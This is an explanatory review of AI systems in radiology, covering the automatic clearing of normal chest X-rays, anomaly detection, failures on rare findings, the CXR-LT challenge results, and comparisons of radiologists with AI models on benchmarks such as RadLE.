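The following year the team used the category "unremarkable", which includes completely normal X-rays and those with minor findings from a predefined list. Of 1,961 X-rays, 730 (37%) were unremarkable. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* reports that the AI, with its sensitivity set at 99%, could clear 344 of these, or 17.5% of all the X-rays. That is more than twice the share in the earlier study at nearly the same sensitivity. The two studies had different patients, so the change in definition may not explain the whole gain.

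Schalekamp and colleagues' data show the effect on risk because their radiologists sorted the findings by importance. They classed wires in the breastbone from heart surgery and calcium in the aorta as clinically irrelevant, an enlarged heart as relevant, and a mass as urgent. The table shows how many cleared X-rays contained a disqualifying finding, under three definitions of "disqualifying".

| Threshold | X-rays cleared | Errors if any finding counts | Errors if only relevant or urgent findings count | Errors if only urgent findings count |
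|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 314 | 60 (19%) | 15 (5%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| Manufacturer's default | 753 | 311 (41%) | 109 (14%) | 28 (3.7%) |

The cautious threshold would have removed 15% of the hospitals' chest X-rays from the radiologists' workload, and the default threshold would have removed 36%. The default is risky, but how risky depends a good deal on which column of the table is used.

Radiologists also disagree about how to classify findings. The Dutch team classed abnormalities of the lung's supporting tissue as urgent. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, which used X-rays from health screening, classed interstitial lung disease, a disease of that same tissue, as an "insignificant" lesion. The difference may be justified, since a hospital patient with breathing trouble and a person at a routine check-up need different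 things from the report, but a product tuned to one definition could be unsafe where the other applies.

All this makes published reductions in radiologists' workload hard to compare. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, in which AI sorted between 15.0% and 99.8% of chest X-rays without a radiologist. They attribute most of the spread to the patients, since people at a screening centre are healthier than people in hospital. But the 28% the review lists for Plesner's 2023 study is a share of the normal X-rays, not of all X-rays, and the system that sorted 99.8% missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

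Counting errors also doesn't show how serious they are. When Plesner's team set the AI in the 2024 study to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' reports, 87.2%, it made critical misses in 27 of the 1,231 X-rays with significant findings, compared with 14 for the reports. Plesner thought the difference was probably because radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an image, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). At sensitivities of 95.4% and above, the AI made no more critical misses than the reports.

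### Learning only from normal images

In anomaly detection, developers train a network on healthy images alone, and it flags whatever differs from them. The method should suit rare diseases, because developers do not have to list the diseases or collect examples of them.

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, compared six methods. In the most common type, the network compresses each healthy scan into a short code and then rebuilds the scan from the code. Training adjusts the network until the copy closely matches the original. When the network later receives a scan with a tumour, it should rebuild the healthy parts well and the tumour badly, because it has never had to draw one. The software then compares the scan and the copy point by point:

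error = (original brightness − rebuilt brightness)².

It flags every point where the error exceeds a threshold.

Githinji, Gul and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task* that the network must copy images well, but not too well. If it is too flexible, it will copy the tumour too, and the error disappears. If it is too constrained, it will lose the fine detail of healthy anatomy and flag those areas as abnormal.

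Frotscher and colleagues trained their methods on scans from healthy people aged 6 to 89, with nearly 3,000 scans for each of two MRI types. They then tested the methods on scans showing tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and age-related damage. Their main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area marked by both the software and the experts, divided by the sum of the areas each marked. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, and no method was consistently the best. The methods were most likely to miss small and faint lesions. They raised more false alarms in healthy older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. Adding healthy scans to the training set improved results only modestly, which suggests that the methods themselves are more of a problem than a shortage of examples.

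One weakness is that the error measures how unusual something is, and unusual things are often harmless. Suppose one appearance occurs in 1 in 1,000 people, both healthy people and those with cancer. A second occurs in 1 in 100 healthy people and 30 in 100 people with cancer. Finding the first does not change the odds of cancer, while finding the second multiplies them by 30. A system trained only on images of healthy people will score the first as more suspicious, because it is rarer among them. To rank the two correctly, it would also need data on how often each appearance occurs in people with disease.

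Some of the training images may also show disease. *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a large set of normal images and a smaller, more certain set. Images in the smaller set were selected because their labels or descriptions give positive evidence that no abnormality is visible, but even these may contain overlooked disease. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) cites work in which detection became significantly worse when only 3% of the training scans were diseased.

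Researchers are trying to improve how these systems predict what a healthy scan should look like. *CADD* (2025) builds information about the patient into the model so that, in principle, it could judge an 80-year-old's brain by what is usual at 80. Githinji and colleagues had their network take account of similar healthy scans while it learned to copy each one. On a public set of brain images, the share of flagged images that really had a tumour rose from 70% to 77%, while the share of tumours caught fell only from 92% to 91%. Their figures imply that about a third of the test images showed tumours. Tumours are much rarer in ordinary practice, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

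### How radiologists learn what normal looks like

Radiologists learn the range of normal mainly by seeing many normal images. In the Budapest hospital, as in many others, trainees interpret the X-rays first and specialists check them. If a trainee reports an accessory ossicle as a fracture, the specialist corrects the mistake, and the trainee will probably recognise the next one.

Experience seems to matter. Huo and colleagues asked five doctors to look for fractures in 82 X-rays of children's hips. They measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen broken hip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unbroken one. Two radiologists with 12 and 15 years' experience scored 0.87 and 0.86. A radiologist with two years' experience scored 0.75, and two emergency physicians scored 0.74 and 0.71. With help from AI, the junior radiologist reached 0.85.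 The study had only five readers, and the AUC combines missed fractures with false alarms, so it only partly reflects knowledge of normal bones.

Nash and colleagues write that identifying a normal image with confidence is sometimes considered harder than identifying disease. They worry that trainees will not learn to do it if AI removes the normal X-rays, and that experienced radiologists who see mostly abnormal ones may gradually change their idea of where normal ends. They give no measurements of either effect, but the Dutch figures suggest how much exposure to normal images radiologists could lose. Before AI removed any X-rays, 49% of the 1,670 were normal or had only irrelevant findings. Among those left for radiologists, that share would fall to 38% at the cautious threshold and 18% at the default threshold, where only 37 of the remaining 917 X-rays would be completely normal.

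Nash and colleagues suggest giving trainees selected normal X-rays in teaching sessions, or having them report some that the AI has already cleared. Experienced radiologists could receive a random share of the normal ones. This would give the department back some of the work the software saved.

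## Why do trained detectors fail on rare cases?

A detector learns from the images in its training set, and most training sets contain very few images of any rare condition. Cases can be rare in different ways. The disease may be rare. A common disease may take a rare form, such as a broken hip in which the crack barely shows. Or a patient may have an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, such as a collapsed lung and a severely curved spine. A change that helps a detector with one kind of rare case may not help with the others.

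### Too few examples

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are:

average loss = (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image *N*) ÷ *N*.

For a yes-or-no question, the network gives each image a probability *p* that the disease is present. The usual loss is −ln *p* if the image shows the disease and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, so the loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one.

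Suppose 20 of 200,000 training X-rays show a certain disease. A network could ignore the images and give every X-ray a 0.0001 probability of showing it. Its loss would be 9.2 on each of the 20 and 0.0001 on each of the others, an average of about 0.001. Learning to recognise the disease perfectly could therefore lower the average loss by only 0.001. For a finding present in 40,000 of the X-rays, giving every image a probability of 0.2 produces an average loss of 0.5. Reducing that loss by 0.2% would lower the average as much as learning to recognise the rare disease perfectly.

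The rare disease also seldom appears during training. If the network processes eight images at a time, one pass through the set takes 25,000 steps, and at least 24,980 of them include no example of the disease. A large network can memorise the 20 images of it. It may classify them all correctly from incidental details, such as a pacemaker in one and a tilted shoulder in another, and then miss the disease in a new image.

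### A closed list of labels

A detector can output only the labels its developers gave it. If it must assign exactly one, an unfamiliar disease will get the label it most resembles. Chest X-ray software usually scores each label separately, so an unfamiliar disease can score low on all of them, and the user will take that to mean "no finding".

A detector can learn from its training data to call an abnormal image normal. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of chest X-rays in which "No Finding" originally meant only that none of the listed abnormalities was present. When researchers expanded the list from 14 labels to 26, an image marked "No Finding" under the old list could fit one of the 12 added labels. Lin and colleagues replaced "No Finding" with "Normal", for X-rays whose reports mentioned no heart or lung abnormality. Their list has 45 labels, though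 they cite an estimate of more than 4,500 possible findings.

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise three diseases but not six others, including fractures and collapsed lungs. When one of those six appeared alone, the networks were prone to classify the X-ray as disease-free.

The networks' performance on unlisted diseases depended on their training. One network was trained without any X-rays showing those diseases. Another was trained on X-rays that showed them but were not labeled with their names, so it could still learn that these X-rays were not disease-free. Its AUC was 0.028 higher on X-rays with only an unlisted disease, so labeling an X-ray as abnormal helps a little, even without naming the disease. None of the six diseases is truly rare, so the experiment may understate the problem for diseases that resemble nothing in the training set.

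### Averages that hide a failing subgroup

One label can cover several forms of a disease. Suppose a test includes 1,000 patients with the disease, 900 with the common form and 100 with a rare one. A detector with a sensitivity of 98% for the common form and 50% for the rare form finds 882 + 50 = 932 of them, an overall sensitivity of 93.2%. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would not know that the software misses half of the rare cases.

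Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a network that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to let out trapped air. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, meaning doctors had already found and treated them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for those cases but 0.77 for patients without a drain, who were untreated and in danger.

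The same researchers looked at a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of a less common type in the neck of the thighbone. That less common type made up an eighth of the 643 fractures but about seven of the twelve that the network missed.

Some failures had causes other than rarity. In a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a network had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with worn joints, although the hardware was much rarer (11% against 43%). Metal is easy to see, and only 60% of the worn joints were labelled abnormal, so the network was trained to treat many of them as normal.

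### Shortcuts

The network for collapsed lungs had probably learned to detect the drain. A feature like this, which accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't part of it, is called a shortcut. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues showed that a network trained to detect pneumonia could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on features such as text markers on the X-ray, and did much worse on images from elsewhere. Because most cases are typical, a network that uses a shortcut can do well on average and still fail on cases where the accompanying feature is missing.

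Vision-language models can also take a shortcut by answering from the wording of the question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, then repeated questions about particular findings with another patient's X-ray. LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, and 13.6% when the same answer was still correct. Three other vision-language models and a network without language did use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

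A medical language model that received no images scored 55.3% on the full set. This was higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4, but only 3.3 percentage points above the 52.0% that answering no every time would have scored. On questions that required the image, the best vision-language model was 10.4 percentage points ahead of the text-only model in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, so the X-rays contained most of the answers.

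A model might keep its old answer after the X-ray is swapped because it ignored or misread the new image, and the swap test cannot distinguish the two. Lotfinia and colleagues got clearer evidence from a second experiment, in which they blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding. The three vision-language models that used the image changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers.

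When given random noise instead of an X-ray, the same three models either declined to answer or said that the finding was absent. The questions were mostly about common findings, but for a rare disease, "absent" is nearly always the right answer, so a model could give it by default and still have excellent accuracy.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) calls an answer a "mirage" when it appears to rest on an image but the model has none. A written explanation doesn't rule this out. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning can be fluent and seem to describe an image while being "anchored to no image at all".

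### A different hospital, scanner or population

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and their practices, such as how often they X-ray people in bed. A common disease usually appears in the training set under many of these conditions. If a rare disease has only 20 examples, they may all come from one hospital, in which case the network cannot learn which of their shared features are signs of the disease.

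The CXR-LT challenges, competitions in recognising common and rare findings on chest X-rays, provide some evidence on why trained detectors fail on rare cases. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which teams trained their software on 142,928 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels for 30 findings taken from the radiologists' reports. The organisers tested the software on 1,400 X-rays that radiologists had labelled directly.

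The main measure was average precision. For each finding, the software ranks the test images from most to least suspicious. At each image that really shows the finding, the organisers calculate what share of the images up to and including that one show it, and then average those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the finding's prevalence. The overall score is the mean over all findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

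A slightly smaller X-ray would hardly affect a radiologist's reading, but small changes to the images lowered the winning team's score from 0.585 to 0.529. The organisers had enlarged or shrunk the images by 10%, moved them by 10% and added noise to about half of them.

In a paper also titled *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, the second-placed team (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested its software on an American collection. Average precision on frontal X-rays was 0.196 there, compared with 0.419 on Spanish ones. The change of hospital may explain only part of the drop, because the collections shared only seven labels and average precision depends on how common each finding is.

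Tests on images from outside sources can also be too easy. In a separate task, every team scored higher on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health than on the Spanish ones. Dong and colleagues suspect the US images were easier because they had searched reports for likely examples and kept only those that radiologists confirmed, which may have favoured obvious cases.

Some differences between scanners are hard to notice. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subtle changes in how a machine acquires an image can reduce accuracy without triggering alarms for unusual images.

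### How the best systems did on rare findings

The table gives the average precision of the three leading teams in 2026, with the findings grouped by how often they occur.

| Frequency of finding | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.835 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.695 |
| Medium (1% to 10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.424 |
| Rare (0.1% to 1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.435 |
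| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.381 |

Scores mostly fall as findings become rarer. The main exception is the winner's 0.826 in the bottom row, an average over six findings, some of which must have had very few test cases. For hydropneumothorax, which is air and fluid together around the lung, the winner scored a perfect 1.000 and the fourth team scored 0.167, or one sixth. We would expect these scores if the test set had only one case, which the winner ranked first and the fourth team ranked sixth. A slightly different test set could have changed the row substantially.

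Detection also depends on how distinctive a finding looks. One of the six very rare findings is the azygos lobe, a harmless variant in which a vein crosses the upper right lung and leaves a fine curved line. The winner scored 0.946 on the azygos lobe but 0.129 on masses, which were less rare and much more important. No other team reached 0.07 on masses.

### Giving rare findings more weight

The most direct remedy for a lack of examples is to multiply the loss for each finding by a weight that is larger for rare findings. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) gives the winning team's formula. For a finding with *n* training images, the weight is proportional to

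[(1 − 0.9999) ÷ (1 − 0.9999ⁿ)]^α,

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, a finding with 20 images gets about 490 times the weight of one with 40,000. That would put the two findings in the earlier example on an equal footing, because perfect detection of the common one was worth about 490 times as much.

The team also used resampling, which makes the network train on images of rare findings more often. It repeated each image according to its rarest finding, by a factor of √(*T* ÷ *f*) up to a cap, where *f* is the finding's frequency and *T* is a threshold. If *T* were 1%, an image of a disease found in 0.01% of X-rays would appear ten times as often, if the cap allowed it. Twenty such images would become 200 training examples, but they would still show the same 20 patients.

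Sulake (2026) tested a related method in *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*. The method requires the network to be more certain about rare findings before an answer counts as right, and gives those findings more weight late in training. It raised the same network's score from 0.325 with the ordinary loss to 0.424. A larger, more modern network raised the score again, to 0.522.

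These gains are fragile. Sulake's entry scored only 0.395 in the official test, which Sulake attributes partly to tuning the software too closely to the development images. Another loss function designed for unbalanced data scored 0.067 when Sulake tried it, though the third- and fourth-placed teams both used a version of it. Most of the leading teams corrected for rarity in some way, but the gap in performance between common and rare findings remained. Dong and colleagues conclude that reweighting and resampling "remain insufficient".

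### Learning from reports instead of labels

Hospitals have millions of X-rays with written reports, and the reports mention far more conditions than any list of labels. A vision-language model can learn by matching each X-ray with its own report, much as Harrison.ai's image network did. To look for a disease, the user describes it in writing and the model scores each image by how closely it matches the description, so nobody has to label examples of the disease.

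The 2026 challenge tested this with six findings for which the teams could not use labelled examples. The winning team used a model trained on American X-rays and reports, and scored 0.432. This is not comparable with 0.129, the best score on the equivalent task in 2024, because every test image in 2026 showed at least one of the six findings. That made a high score much easier. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists entries that did no better than chance and still scored 0.169.

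The winner's results varied greatly by finding. The middle column shows roughly what a random ranking would score.

| Finding | Share of the 384 test images | Winner's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 0.71 | 0.878 |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 0.09 | 0.640 |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 0.09 | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 0.07 | 0.305 |
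| Osteopenia (thin bones) | 0.04 | 0.127 |
| Infarction (tissue that has lost its blood supply) | 0.01 | 0.023 |

The results for bullae and goitres are impressive for a system that had no labelled examples of them, but the reports it learned from may well have mentioned both. A disease that is rare among patients is also rare in reports, so this method reduces the need for labels more than the need for examples.

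Further training on the challenge's own images helped little with the hardest findings. When Cho and colleagues trained CheXzero, an earlier model of this kind, on those images, its average score rose from 0.319 to 0.339 on the findings they had held back, but only from 0.313 to 0.315 on the group they called critical and rare.

### Synthetic images and broader training

Another approach is to create artificial examples. One team in the 2024 challenge used an image generator to produce 100 X-rays for each rare disease. It scored 0.136 on findings present in less than 1% of images, and two teams that used reweighting scored 0.133 and 0.136. All three scored about 0.57 on common findings. Lin and colleagues take these scores as a sign that both methods can help, but none of the teams' results show what the same system would have scored without the method. A generator also has to learn what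 a rare disease looks like, and its 100 images may be variations of the few cases it was trained on.

Developers can also start with a network already trained on a larger collection of images. This is now standard, though a larger collection does not guarantee a better result. In 2026 the fourth-placed team started with a network trained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays and scored 0.430, while the third-placed team started with one trained on everyday photographs and scored 0.460. The two systems differed in other ways, so these scores don't show how much the chest X-rays helped.

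General-purpose models take this approach furthest, because they learn from many kinds of text and images and are not built for one diagnostic task. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 general-purpose and medical models on questions about 403 rare diseases. On diagnosis, the best medical model scored 52.0 out of 100 and the best general-purpose model scored 76.6. On questions that required combining several kinds of image, the corresponding scores were 27.3 and 70.8.

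The leading general-purpose models were probably much larger, which could explain the gap. But two models of equal size also differed. The medical model Lingshu-32B scored higher than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-32B at diagnosis (49.8 to 46.9) but lower at combining images (8.7 to 21.2). Ning and colleagues suggest that medical training improves recall of familiar patterns but weakens other abilities. They took their questions from published case reports, which may have been in some models' training data, and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested.

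### Rare forms and rare combinations

Most of these remedies require the rare case to have its own label. Reweighting makes all cases with a given label count more in training, and a collapsed lung without a drain has the same label as one with a drain. If a developer gave all collapsed lungs ten times the weight in data like Oakden-Rayner's, 80% of the extra weight would go to patients who already had a drain, so training would reward the network even more for detecting the drain.

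For rare forms of a common disease, developers can train the network to do as well as possible on its worst subgroup instead of on average. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume the developer knows the subgroups, and that the recorded information often doesn't match the subgroups that matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by sorting images by the network's internal representations of them. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where chest drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and 17% in a group with many. It did not separate the worn joints in the limb X-rays.

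Findings can occur in too many combinations to label them all. Thirty findings can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Resampling images by their rarest finding does not help with two common findings that seldom occur together. But the presence of an unusual additional finding may not matter much. Shi and colleagues found that their networks could still detect a listed disease when an unlisted one was also present, about as well as a network trained on all the diseases.

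The synthetic X-rays in the 2024 challenge came closest to a remedy for rare combinations, because the team prompted the generator for several abnormalities at once, such as a collapsed lung with fluid around it. The published results score each finding separately, so they do not show whether the software got better at recognising combinations.

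## Are human experts better than AI on rare findings?

Trained detectors do worse on rare findings than on common ones, but radiologists might too. The long-tail hypothesis is that people can learn from few examples, so their advantage over software should be greatest where examples are scarce. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, tested this on chest X-rays and concluded that software had already overtaken radiologists on both rare and common conditions.

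### A direct test on 79 conditions

The data came from an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital through a remote interface. Each radiologist read between 30 and 120 of the 324 cases. Instead of writing a report, they set a slider to show how probable they thought each of 79 conditions was. Agarwal and colleagues used only the readings made without help from AI.

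Two systems scored the same X-rays. CheXpert is a conventional detector that was trained on 224,316 labelled X-rays and reports 12 conditions. CheXzero is a vision-language model that was trained on more than 377,000 X-rays and their reports, without labels. For each condition, it scores how much better the image fits a phrase stating that the condition is present than one stating that it is absent. Neither system's training data included the test cases. Langlotz, whose argument the study was designed to test, had helped develop both systems, as had Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors.

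Many of the 79 conditions have no definitive test that could settle who was right. The researchers therefore took the average probability given by a panel of chest specialists as their standard. They measured each reader by concordance, which is the chance that the reader puts two X-rays in the same order as the panel does:

concordance = (pairs in the panel's order + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs that the panel rated differently.

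Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. If the panel were always certain, concordance would be the same as the AUC.

| Reader | Conditions assessed | Average concordance on those | Average over all 79, with 0.5 for any not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 | under 0.54 |

The CheXpert row supports part of Langlotz's case. CheXpert's 12 conditions made up less than 60% of everything the panel thought was present, and it did worse than the radiologists on the full list.

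CheXzero's results count against the hypothesis that human experts are better than AI on rare findings. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the 12 conditions that both CheXpert and CheXzero covered into three groups by prevalence. CheXpert did much worse in the rarest group, and the radiologists did slightly worse. CheXzero's performance depended less on prevalence, and it beat the radiologists in all three groups. *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail*, a conference draft of the article by Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, gives the same comparison for the whole list of conditions. In the rarest third, the radiologists were only marginally better than chance.

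The draft also shows that CheXzero's concordance varied more across conditions than the radiologists' did, ranging from 0.45 to 0.94 compared with 0.52 to 0.72. The radiologists still did better than CheXzero on a few conditions. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, which suggests that the radiologists and the software were using different features of the image.

If the hypothesis were right, the radiologists would have had a lead over the AI that grew as conditions became rarer. They had no lead to begin with, which Agarwal and colleagues count as evidence against the hypothesis, at least for chest X-rays.

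### Ranking patients and finding them

A good radiologist could get a concordance of 0.58, even though that is close to the score for guessing. Suppose the panel gives one X-ray out of ten a 40% chance of showing a rare disease, and gives the other nine different chances, all below 5%. Ten X-rays form 45 pairs. A radiologist who picks out the suspicious X-ray and rates the other nine at zero gets 9 pairs right and ties on 36, which count half, for a concordance of (9 + 18) ÷ 45 = 0.60. Software that puts the other nine in exactly the panel's order but ranks the suspicious one last gets 36 ÷ 45 = 0.80. The software scores higher, but it would have missed the patient whom the radiologist would have correctly sent for a CT scan.

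Software rarely produces ties because its scores run to many decimal places. The article does not report how often the radiologists left several sliders at the same point, so it is unclear how much ties lowered their average.

The example is extreme, but for 45 of the 79 conditions, the panel gave no X-ray a probability above 50%. In the draft's rarest third of conditions, the panel's average probability was below 0.2%, or less than one expected patient per condition across 324 X-rays. For those conditions, the study mainly measured how well readers could rank X-rays that probably did not show the disease. CheXzero did this better than chance, so its scores contained some information. But it might have done so by ranking sicker-looking chests higher for every disease, as a panel might also do.

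The choice of standard could also have favoured the software because CheXzero learned from the reports of many radiologists. Its scores may therefore be closer to an average opinion than any one radiologist's, without being closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues also measured the gap between the reader's probability and the panel's, and some of their conclusions depended on which measure they used. They prefer concordance because anyone who gives every rare disease a low probability will have a small gap. That is a good reason, but neither measure shows who would have found more patients with rare diseases.

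The radiologists may not have been at their best either. They were in an experiment and had to consider 79 sliders where they would normally write a few sentences.

The study also did not test whether people need fewer examples, which is the reason behind the hypothesis. In a collection of 377,000 X-rays, a condition found in 1 out of 1,000 would appear about 377 times. A radiologist who read 20,000 chest X-rays a year would take almost 19 years to see as many cases. CheXzero could therefore learn much less from each example than a person does and still perform better. This limitation matters more to psychology than to the future of radiologists, because employers would care about which performs better, not why.

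Agarwal and colleagues caution that turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, and that choosing one is particularly difficult for rare conditions. They do not claim that CheXzero could replace anyone.

### A system for the whole abdomen

In September 2026, *Science* published a study of a much more capable system, developed by Alibaba's research institute and a Zhejiang University hospital. *RADAR* describes a vision-language model that learned from more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and their reports, without manual labels. It covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures.

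Matching a whole scan with a whole report had worked poorly for the abdomen, where a small abnormality is easily lost among many organs. Zhang Jianpeng, one of the developers, watched radiologists work and noticed that they check one organ at a time, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). So the developers divided each scan into organs and matched each organ with the part of the report about it.

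RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 over the 146 findings, and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, where the tests covered between 68 and 136 findings. For four cancers the developers had laboratory results from tissue, a better standard than a panel's opinion, and the AUC ranged from 0.891 to 0.984. They also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals. On average, RADAR was more accurate than 23 of them, and the three who did better were all senior.

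This is stronger evidence than the chest X-ray study because it includes accuracy as well as ranking. But the averages combine common and rare findings, and the four cancers are not rare. An average AUC of 0.913 also allows many errors. Suppose the scores of patients with and without a finding form two bell curves of equal width. A threshold with 99% specificity would then detect only about 34% of the patients who had the finding. Lowering the threshold to detect 90% of them would reduce specificity to about 74%. If all 146 findings were set that way, a scan with nothing wrong would cause about 38 false alarms.

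Real scores won't follow this pattern exactly, and there cannot have been so many false alarms in the reader test. 新智元 reports that when the 26 radiologists used RADAR, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their average reading time fell by 30.7%.

### Naming the disease

CheXzero and RADAR are given the name of a finding and judge whether it is present, but a radiologist with an unusual scan has to come up with the name. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on this harder task, using 50 difficult cases that radiologists contributed. Each case was a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with no patient history, and the reader had to give the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

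Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of five models, scored 30%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. In a separate run, increasing GPT-5's reasoning time from 10 to 66 seconds per case raised its score only from 25% to 26%.

Some of GPT-5's errors fit the long-tail explanation. When shown several unusual chest images, including one of scimitar syndrome (a malformation of the veins that drain the lung), it mostly diagnosed everyday emergencies such as pneumonia or a blood clot. Datta and colleagues think this is probably because those conditions are so common in public image collections.

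The paper's published average scores for humans do not quite match the averages implied by its results for the three types of image. The table compares them.

| Reader | CT (24 cases) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) | Implied average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79% | 98% | 89% | 87% | 83% |
| Trainees | 57% | 58% | 53% | 56% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 45% | 31% | 30% | 30% |
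| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 35% | 22% | 29% | 29% |

The models' figures agree, but the trainees cannot have averaged 45% if they scored at least 53% on every type of image.

In November 2025 the same team gave the 50 cases to Google's newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the interface for programmers. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees. If the trainees really scored 56%, the model only matched them. Either way, it scored at least 26 percentage points below the qualified radiologists.

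Gemini 3.0 Pro solved a case of acute appendicitis in which GPT-5 had failed to find the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel problem. Appendicitis is one of the most common surgical emergencies, so a disease doesn't have to be rare to be hard to identify on an image. RadLE also required each case to be of a kind that both radiologists who chose the set had encountered in the previous five years, which would exclude most very rare conditions.

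### When a wrong answer costs points

The second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, came out in summer 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. Readers rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The maximum was 2,000 points, or 10 per case. For an answer with full confidence that has a probability *p* of being right,

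expected points = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

A reader who is less than 50% sure therefore does better to admit it. Someone who answered every case with full confidence and got 60% right would finish with 400 points, but would have finished with 1,200 by admitting not knowing the other 40%.

The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. If only correct answers counted, Gemini 3 Pro would have ranked first among the models and scored close to the radiologists. Much of the radiologists' lead therefore came from matching their confidence to what they knew. Many low-scoring models, especially openly available and medical ones, attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

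The radiologists themselves scored less than half the maximum. People can also be overconfident about difficult images. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, reports an Israeli study in which professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-ray cases correctly but remained very confident.

### Rare diseases with a written history

GPT-5 did far better in the rare-disease test by Ning and colleagues than in RadLE, and the diseases in that test were certainly rarer than appendicitis. GPT-5 scored 75.9 out of 100 on diagnosis. An answer that did not name the exact disease could earn at most 20 points, so GPT-5 must have named it in at least 70% of cases.

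The most likely explanation is the written account of each case that Ning and colleagues gave the models, with the diagnosis removed, along with several images on average. A rare disease often has an unusual combination of symptoms and test results, and a model trained on a lot of medical writing may recognise it with little information from the images. RadLE didn't include these written accounts. But Ning and colleagues' test can't show whether doctors or models are better, because no doctors took it and the models may have seen some of the case reports in training.

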